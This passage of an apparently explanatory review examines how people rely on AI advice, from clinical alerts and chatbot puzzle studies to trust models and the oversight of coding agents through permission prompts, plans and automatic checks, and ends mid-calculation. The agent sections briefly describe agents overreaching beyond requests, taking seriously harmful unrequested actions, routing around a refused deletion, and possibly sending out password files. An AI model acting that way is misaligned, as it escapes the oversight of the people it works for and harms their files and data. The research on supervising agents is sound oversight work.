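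In cases where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The false alarms therefore changed about 40% of their verdicts. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The 30 readings per group probably came from three readers judging ten cases each, so the lack of any effect on very experienced readers could be due to which three took part.

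*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger simulated study, with 223 health professionals. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, while right advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times as likely. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less, so that figure is probably an odds ratio. If people would otherwise be right half the time, multiplying their odds by ten would make them right 91% of the time.

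Doctors don't always follow good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The physicians must have rejected some right answers or never obtained them from the model. An experiment that shows everyone the same suggestions can't detect failures to obtain the right answer.

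### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Researchers don't plant wrong advice in a working clinic, and the correct diagnosis may never become clear. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used the GPT-4o language model to review a clinician's notes whenever she moved on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant moderate concerns and could be ignored, and a red pop-up meant serious concerns. The clinician had to acknowledge the pop-up but did not have to change anything.

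From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts without displaying them. The two groups' visits add up to 39,579, although the total in the abstract is 39,849.

Penda tracked the share of visits that clinicians "left in red", meaning the tool's last rating of at least one part of the visit was red. At first the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who did not, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Penda then cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds, coached the clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% for the others.

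These figures give a rough idea of how often clinicians acted on an alert, because a visit that doesn't start red can turn red later. Near the end of the study, about 35% of visits in the group with alerts started with a red verdict and 20% ended with one, so clinicians resolved the problem in roughly 43% of the visits that started red. In the shadow group, where clinicians didn't see alerts, 45–50% of visits started red and 40% ended red. Clinicians there resolved the problem in 11–20% of the visits that started red, perhaps by adding missing details as the visit went on.

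Acting on an alert is only a good decision if the alert is right. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts reviewed 5,666 of the visits. They found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of the visits left in red for diagnosis and 20.5% of those left in green, whether or not the clinician had seen the colour. Diagnoses left in red were therefore more likely to be wrong, but more than half of them seemed acceptable to the reviewers. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour.

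A clinician who followed every red alert would probably have changed some sound decisions. By the end of the study, about a tenth of the clinicians with alerts ended no visits with a red alert still showing. They may have stopped making the mistakes that triggered alerts or agreed with everything the tool proposed, and Penda's measure can't distinguish between the two.

The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with alerts. Judging by other figures in the paper, diagnostic errors fell from about 34.5% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, when clinicians left most red alerts unresolved, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, which could be chance. Acting on more alerts seems to have improved care. But care would improve whenever most alerts are right, even if clinicians were no better at telling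 good alerts from bad ones.

The green ticks could also mislead people. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term "omission error" for failing to act because an AI gave no warning. At Penda, the reviewers found treatment errors in a third of the visits left green for treatment. A log of alerts can't show how many of those errors a clinician would have caught without the tick.

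Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They judged only the written record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients of clinicians with alerts said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

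### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people question a chatbot's answers to logic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

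In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option of consulting a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles.

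People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer without critical thought.

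The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it. The last two columns are calculated from these rates and are approximate because they combine people with different habits.

| Experiment and condition | *a1* | *a0* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
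| 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People readily accepted the suggested answers and were poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. With a 30-second limit, they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but the time limit had no statistically significant effect on this difference. The wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, which may make them easy to accept in a hurry.

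In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, following the right ones a little more often and the wrong ones much less often than other participants did. A general distrust of the chatbot would have reduced both rates. They probably solved more puzzles themselves, since they were right 64.2% of the time on a puzzle without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% for the others. Because they received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

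The word "surrender" may not fit every response that Shaw and Nave applied it to. They counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and correctly overriding one as "offloading", meaning that the person used the AI as an aid to their own reasoning. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, 73.2% of their responses counted as surrender. But that category would include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, as well as someone who copied the answer without reading.

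The experiments also didn't ask people for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so we can't tell directly how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the first experiment, people adopted about 80% of the wrong answers they saw, but people working alone got 54% wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally well alone, it changed their answer from right to wrong in about 26% of the cases where they saw a wrong answer. The figure would be smaller if weaker solvers consulted it more.

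Participants also had little reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time, so accepting most of its answers may have seemed sensible. Even with such unusually bad advice, people in the first experiment solved an average of about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone. Shaw and Nave mention that they used one type of puzzle in a controlled setting and that each person took part only once.

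In the experiments, people who scored higher on a three-item questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

### Explanations

Explanations should help people tell good advice from bad if they make wrong answers easy to spot, as the highlighted routes did for people solving the hardest mazes. Most explanations don't expose errors as clearly. The medical education review reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

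Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw explanations for its most likely answer or its top two. People who also saw explanations did better than those who didn't when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. This happens when people become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

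Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI, and people did follow it more often than an ideal decision-maker would have. However, Guo and colleagues found that this reduced people's performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss. A warning against relying on the AI too much would therefore have helped little.

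There is less evidence on explanations from language models. Studies in medicine have mostly tested whether the models' diagnoses are correct rather than how their explanations affect physicians' decisions, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

### Displayed confidence

An AI can display its overall accuracy or its confidence in each answer. Confidence in each answer can do more to help people tell good advice from bad, because it can show them where to look for errors. Suppose an AI accurately marks half of its answers as 95% certain and the other half as 65% certain. Out of 100 answers, an average of 20 will be wrong, 17.5 of them in the less certain half. A person who checked only that half would examine almost 90% of the errors.

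If the displayed confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, it can't help people choose between them. The colours in the tool used at Penda were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Shaw and Nave recommend confidence scores as a cue that might make people think, but didn't test them.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People did best when they saw both the AI's verdict and its overall accuracy. Their discrimination loss was smaller than that of people who saw the verdict and a heatmap of the words behind it, but their reliance loss was similar.

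This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review and couldn't indicate which verdicts were wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned from the figure how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth, which they couldn't learn from the heatmap. Perhaps people who knew that the AI was usually right overruled it only when they felt very sure. The AI was also so much better than people at this task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which people's judgment can improve on the AI's.

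### Answering first

Asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice made no clear difference to their accuracy in a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants estimated whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's estimate along with the question, and the other made an estimate first and could then revise it.

Guo and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the AI's estimate followed the AI at closer to the best rate than people who saw it immediately, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The comparison is imperfect because people who saw the estimate immediately never recorded an answer of their own.

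One reason may be that people who have already answered don't always look at the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then reassessed them with AI and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who sees the AI agree with her may become more certain without learning anything new about the image.

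## How reliance changes with experience and after errors

How readily people accept advice depends partly on how earlier advice turned out. A doctor who has seen an AI get a hundred cases right may barely check its answers, but may examine the next ten closely after it misses a tumour. Researchers studied such changes long before language models existed, by having people run simulated factories.

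### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave three controls to automatic controllers or work them by hand. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four such experiments.

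The effect of a fault on operators' trust was spread over several trials. Their use of the controllers followed the difference between their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves, rather than trust alone. An operator might therefore switch off a controller she trusted fairly well if she was sure she could do better, or leave on one she distrusted if she trusted herself even less. This might also help explain why inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions so often, since they may have trusted the AI no more than their senior colleagues did but had less confidence in themselves.

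A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9–86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Those biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, found that operators' use of a controller also depended on how much they had already been using it. Some of the model's success therefore comes from stable habits, because a person who nearly always leaves the controllers on is easy to predict, whatever happens to her trust.

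Lee also found that operators checked on automation more often when they distrusted it. This is sensible, but people who trust a system then have fewer chances to notice that it has got worse. In *Trust in automation*, a review of this research, Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't step in, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

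### Modelling trust one result at a time

A simple model treats trust as a number, *T*, between 0 and 1, which moves towards 1 after a success and towards 0 after an error. If people react more strongly to errors, the steps might be 0.1 and 0.3:

after a success, new *T* = *T* + 0.1(1 − *T*)

after an error, new *T* = *T* − 0.3*T*

If trust starts at 0.70, one error lowers it to 0.49. It then takes six successes to pass 0.70 again, with trust reaching 0.699 after the fifth and 0.729 after the sixth.

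A person who follows the unequal rule will also tend to underrate the AI, however long she uses it. If the AI is right with probability *r*, her trust *T* settles around the level where the average gain equals the average loss, or *r* × 0.1(1 − *T*) = (1 − *r*) × 0.3*T*. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, that level is 0.75. With equal steps it would be 0.90, the same as the AI's accuracy.

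Gao and Lee built a more detailed model of the choice between automatic and manual control. In their model, an operator's belief about how well the automation works moves towards the truth, and her trust follows her belief. Her self-confidence changes in the same way. She switches only when her trust and self-confidence differ by more than a threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27. If her self-confidence stays at 0.70, she will turn the automation off when her trust falls below 0.43 but won't turn it on again until her trust rises above 0.97. Between those levels, two people with the same trust and self-confidence may make opposite choices because each stays with the kind of control she was already using.

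Gao and Lee compared a model of how much people use automation with the behaviour of 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials over three days. On some trials, faults made either the automatic or the manual control less reliable. The model accounted for 74–79% of the variance in how much people used the automation. Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data, so these figures don't show how well it would predict new behaviour.

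When Gao and Lee removed the threshold, the fit in one condition fell from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth while real ones usually stayed in one mode for a whole trial. When they let trust follow belief without delay, the fit fell only to 77%. In this experiment, people's reluctance to switch seems to have mattered more than the lag between belief and trust, although belief itself still took time to change.

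The model also distinguishes automation that people can observe without relying on it from automation they can't. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even if she ignores it, but someone at a photocopier has to use the automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Code completion is like the radar, because programmers who reject every suggestion still see new ones. A chatbot is more like the sorter, so someone who stops using one after a few bad answers may never learn that it has improved.

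Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, represent trust as a hidden state that researchers must infer from behaviour. In a simple version, a person would be either trusting, and accept 90% of the AI's advice, or wary, and accept 40%. Each experience with the AI would change her chance of switching states. Li and colleagues contrast this approach with models in which people weigh the costs and benefits of relying on the AI each time. Their model predicted people's reliance in experimental data more accurately than several alternatives did.

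### After people see an AI make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people become less willing to use algorithms after seeing them make errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five experiments, people watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

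Lee and See describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which people neglected automated aids more than human ones, although they said they preferred the automated ones. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to commit to one forecaster. Someone using a coding assistant can reject one suggestion and accept the next, so they can respond to an error without giving up the tool.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when an AI is confidently wrong for a short time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

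The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it showed 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers shown with 70–100% confidence, and then the AI returned to normal. The table shows what happened after runs of different lengths, with earnings measured once the run was over.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 | Correct decisions, to question 40 | Correct decisions, last 20 | Earnings per question |
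|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

One confidently wrong answer had no statistically significant effect on people's bets, but five had a clear and lasting effect. People who saw five bet 1.2 cents less than the control group up to question 40, and 1.5 cents less after it. The simple rule can't explain why the effect lasted. Under that rule, each question on which the displayed confidence is a good guide removes a tenth of the difference in trust between two people, so only about 7% of the difference would remain after 25 such questions. People who saw the five wrong answers may have changed their minds about what type of system they were using. It is easier to represent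 that change as a move to a wary state that people seldom leave.

Longer runs of confidently wrong answers damaged people's judgement more than their willingness to bet. People who saw nine bet about as much as those who saw five, but made many more wrong decisions at first. They had probably learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign, which it no longer was. Their decisions improved towards the end, but they earned little more than half as much per question as people who saw none.

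People reacted less when the AI gave right answers with very low confidence than when it gave wrong answers with high confidence. Distrust also carried over to other subjects. After confidently wrong answers to maths questions, for example, people also bet less on trivia questions, although the effect was smaller than in the subject where the AI had made the errors.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI's answers, because a person who was certain an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. They come closer to measuring trust in the displayed confidence. The results are somewhat erratic, since people who saw three confidently wrong answers earned slightly more than those who saw one. The experiment took 6.7 minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts until the next day.

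Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict each person's next response. For whether someone would agree with the AI, always guessing the more common response was right 69.2% of the time. A model that used only the displayed confidence was right 81.8% of the time, and the best model, which also kept track of past questions, was right 85.0% of the time. History helped more in predicting the size of a bet, reducing the average error from 2.9 cents to 1.8. However, the most useful part of that history was the person's average bet so far, which reflects how boldly they bet in general as well as how much they trust this AI.

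Newer evidence suggests that people don't always stop relying on AI after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, even people who were told after each puzzle whether they were right kept following nearly all of the chatbot's right answers and more than half of its wrong ones. The puzzles were hard, so people may have had little confidence in their own answers, and the chatbot's fluent explanations may also have persuaded them. But these figures cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, so they leave out anyone who had lost faith in it and stopped consulting it.

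### Two years of typing, deleting and switching

Researchers need long logs to see how people's work changes over months, because experiments that last a few minutes can't show it. *Evolving with AI* analyses logs from 800 devices for October 2022 to October 2024, supplied by JetBrains, which makes code editors. Half the devices belonged to people who used the company's AI Assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024, and half to people who never used it. The table shows how much each monthly total rose or fell per month.

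| Monthly total | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

At these rates, after a year an AI user would type about 7,000 more characters and make about 1,200 more deletions a month than at the start. For every 100 extra characters typed, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10. This is consistent with people revising a lot of AI-written code, but the log doesn't record whether the AI wrote the code they deleted. Typing is also an odd measure of productivity here, because the tool is meant to write code for people.

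How the researchers chose the groups may explain part of the contrast. To count as an AI user, a person had to be active in each of the last seven months. Non-users had to be active only in the first and last months, and months with no activity counted as zero. This difference could make AI users' activity appear to grow faster even if the assistant had no effect. The trend lines also begin in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so they include a period before most of these people could have been using an AI assistant in their editor. A straight line fitted to the full two years can't show whether their behaviour changed when they adopted one.

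JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) compared the logs with a survey of 62 developers who used AI. Of these, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. Half reported no change in how often they edited their code, and 53.2% reported no change in how often they switched between tasks or lines of thought. The paper concludes that developers are largely unaware of the changes in their behaviour.

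That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The survey respondents were recruited separately from the people in the logs, and more of them used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot than AI Assistant, so nobody compared a developer's account with her own log. The survey and the logs both point to more editing, with 43.5% of respondents saying they edited more and only 6.5% saying they edited less. Responses about switching were more evenly split, with 25.8% reporting more of it and 21% less. But if the monthly number of returns grows by 6.4 each month, a developer makes only three or four more returns per working day after a year, which would be easy to miss.

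The study's only direct evidence about reliance comes from its survey, because the logs don't record how often people accepted suggestions. Of the respondents, 61.3% said they relied on AI tools more than when they started using them, and 14.5% said they relied on them less. More reliance did not always mean less checking. One regular user told the interviewers that they triple-checked AI-written code and still felt uneasy about it. Another developer had given up on AI because writing the right prompt took too long. The AI users in the logs could not include people who had given up, because the selection rule required continued use of the assistant.

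### Following suggestions in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) tracks reliance over time more directly. It covers customer-support workers whose company introduced a tool that suggested replies during text chats. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, so their count includes what Hutchison and colleagues call slow accepts.

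On average, workers followed 38% of suggestions. At first, those with more than a year in the job followed about 30%, compared with about 37% for those with less than three months. Both groups then followed more, but the experienced workers' rate rose faster, and after about five months the difference had disappeared.

Lee and Moray's work would predict the early difference, because experienced workers had more reason to trust their own replies. The later increase is harder to interpret. Workers may have discovered that the suggestions were good, or stopped reading them so carefully. Some matches may also be coincidences, since a worker who types a standard apology will seem to have followed a suggestion containing the same one.

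### Why acceptance can rise over time

A rising acceptance rate can have several causes that look the same in a log. Suppose 60% of a tool's suggestions are correct, and half of the staff are keen on it while half are sceptical. The keen half accept 60% of correct suggestions and 35% of incorrect ones, while the sceptics accept 30% and 5%. Together they accept 35% of all suggestions. The table shows four changes that would each raise this rate to about 41%.

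| Change | Suggestions that are right | *a1* | *a0* | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 35% |
| People get better at recognising right suggestions | 60% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 41% |
| People accept more of everything | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 41% |
| The model improves | 84% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 41% |
| Three in five sceptics stop using the tool | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 41% |

Even if researchers knew which suggestions were right, they could not use averages alone to distinguish the third row, where everybody has become less careful, from the last row, where nobody has changed. The same problem arises when experienced users of coding agents approve more actions automatically. People can also drop out for the opposite reason, as when developers refuse to join an experiment that requires them to work without AI.

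Following the same people throughout would rule out the possibility that acceptance rose because sceptics left. But it wouldn't separate changes in people from changes in the model, because everyone usually receives a new version at about the same time. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, found lower acceptance with newer versions of the editor. Researchers could separate the two by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version for a few months. If that group also accepted more suggestions over time, the people must have changed, and including a few suggestions known to be right or wrong would show whether they had become better judges or just less careful.

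## Approving, interrupting and correcting AI agents

A programmer using code completion judges one suggestion at a time. A coding agent may read a dozen files, edit three of them and run the tests before she sees anything to judge, so she also has to decide how much of its work to look at. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a person sends about four messages, and each sets off around ten actions. Someone who judged every action would make about 40 decisions per session, and would also have an average of 2,400 words of output to read after each message.

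People can approve or reject an agent's plan before the work starts, answer permission prompts or interrupt the agent during the work, and push back on the result or discard it afterwards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and shows that prompts cover different amounts of work. Claude Code presents a file edit as a diff, which marks the lines that would change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and prompts the user only when an action would reach outside it.

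A refusal can be as hard to interpret as a rejected completion. A programmer who stops an agent from deleting a folder may object to that command or to deleting anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that tools let people show which objection they have. Otherwise, an agent might look for another way to delete the folder.

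### Permission prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each approve 97% of the safe ones. If the first user refuses every dangerous command and the second approves every one, their overall approval rates are 96.9% and 97.0%.

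The 39% shows that people don't simply approve whatever an agent proposes. But a plan contains many choices, and people may reject it only to change one of them. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't written any code yet. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-chat. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. They conclude that people often redirect an agent just before it starts changing code, although the log may record some rejected plans as interruptions.

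Many people choose to skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through a program such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. Allowing Python is almost the same as allowing every command, because an agent can do nearly anything with a Python script. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people had not already chosen to avoid.

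*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. The reports can't show how often people approve actions automatically without any harm.

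### A dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers need to know which commands are dangerous to measure whether people notice them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the prompt.

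Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automatic check in its "auto mode", a model that reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused. By subtraction, the tester and the check both stopped the command in 137 cases, and neither did in 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
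|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it allowed. The commands it allowed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too. Adding human review of only those commands would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

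Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. They may have fallen into a habit of approving, but people who click through prompts without reading them also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so careless testers may be overrepresented in the later group. Randomly assigning testers to see the command after 5 or 50 prompts would help separate the effect of habit from that of careless testers.

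The test measured the testers' wrong-acceptance rate, which was 86.4%, but not how often they or the check refused safe commands. Even a check that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 commands. The test also covered only one kind of decision, so a person who misses a dangerous command might still notice a bad plan or a broken program.

As in other studies with set tasks, the testers had little to lose by missing an error, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the product and published the test to support a change to its default setting. These problems don't make the result worthless, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work.

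Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates do not apply to ordinary sessions. Also, a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

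### Approval as a habit

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the others, 67% did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

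Reviewing the code later can't make up for a careless approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent might, for example, read a file of passwords and send it to a website. Only 21% of the developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and other outside services.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were less careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps some developers learned about the risks by approving something they shouldn't have.

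The survey relies on self-reports, and developers may mean different things by "often". The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. But the survey is independent of the companies that sell agents, and it suggests that approval without close review is common outside Anthropic's test.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether setting rules in advance helps people block agent actions that go beyond the original request. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which overreached in this way. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on an automatic review, and some wrote plain-language rules about which consequences to allow. Salerno and colleagues report in a summary that the rules blocked less overreach than either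 individual approval or automatic review. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. The rules could return a decision to the user, so people who had written them sometimes still had to judge the action themselves.

Salerno and colleagues warn that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. If a tool learned to stop asking after a hundred approvals from a tired user, a temporary lapse of attention would give it permanent permission to act.

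### Fewer decisions to record

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

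The change removes many human decisions from the record, because people don't respond to actions that the check allows. The log of a typical session, with 40 or so actions, might contain no approvals. The remaining prompts will come from unusual cases or from people who turned auto mode off, so researchers can't compare their approval rate with the earlier 97%. If the rate fell to 70%, people might be reading more carefully, or they might be seeing more doubtful actions. Filters that hide code completions cause the same problem.

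Researchers can still study how people supervise agents that run without approval prompts, but the main evidence is now plans, interruptions, messages and the code people keep.

### From approving to monitoring

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next), while experienced users interrupted around 9%.

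Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people should interrupt more in sessions with automatic approval. Anthropic doesn't give separate rates, but it is possible to calculate how different they would have to be. Let *m* be the interruption rate with manual approval and *a* the rate with automatic approval, and suppose that both kinds of session have equally many turns. If neither rate changes with experience, then

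0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

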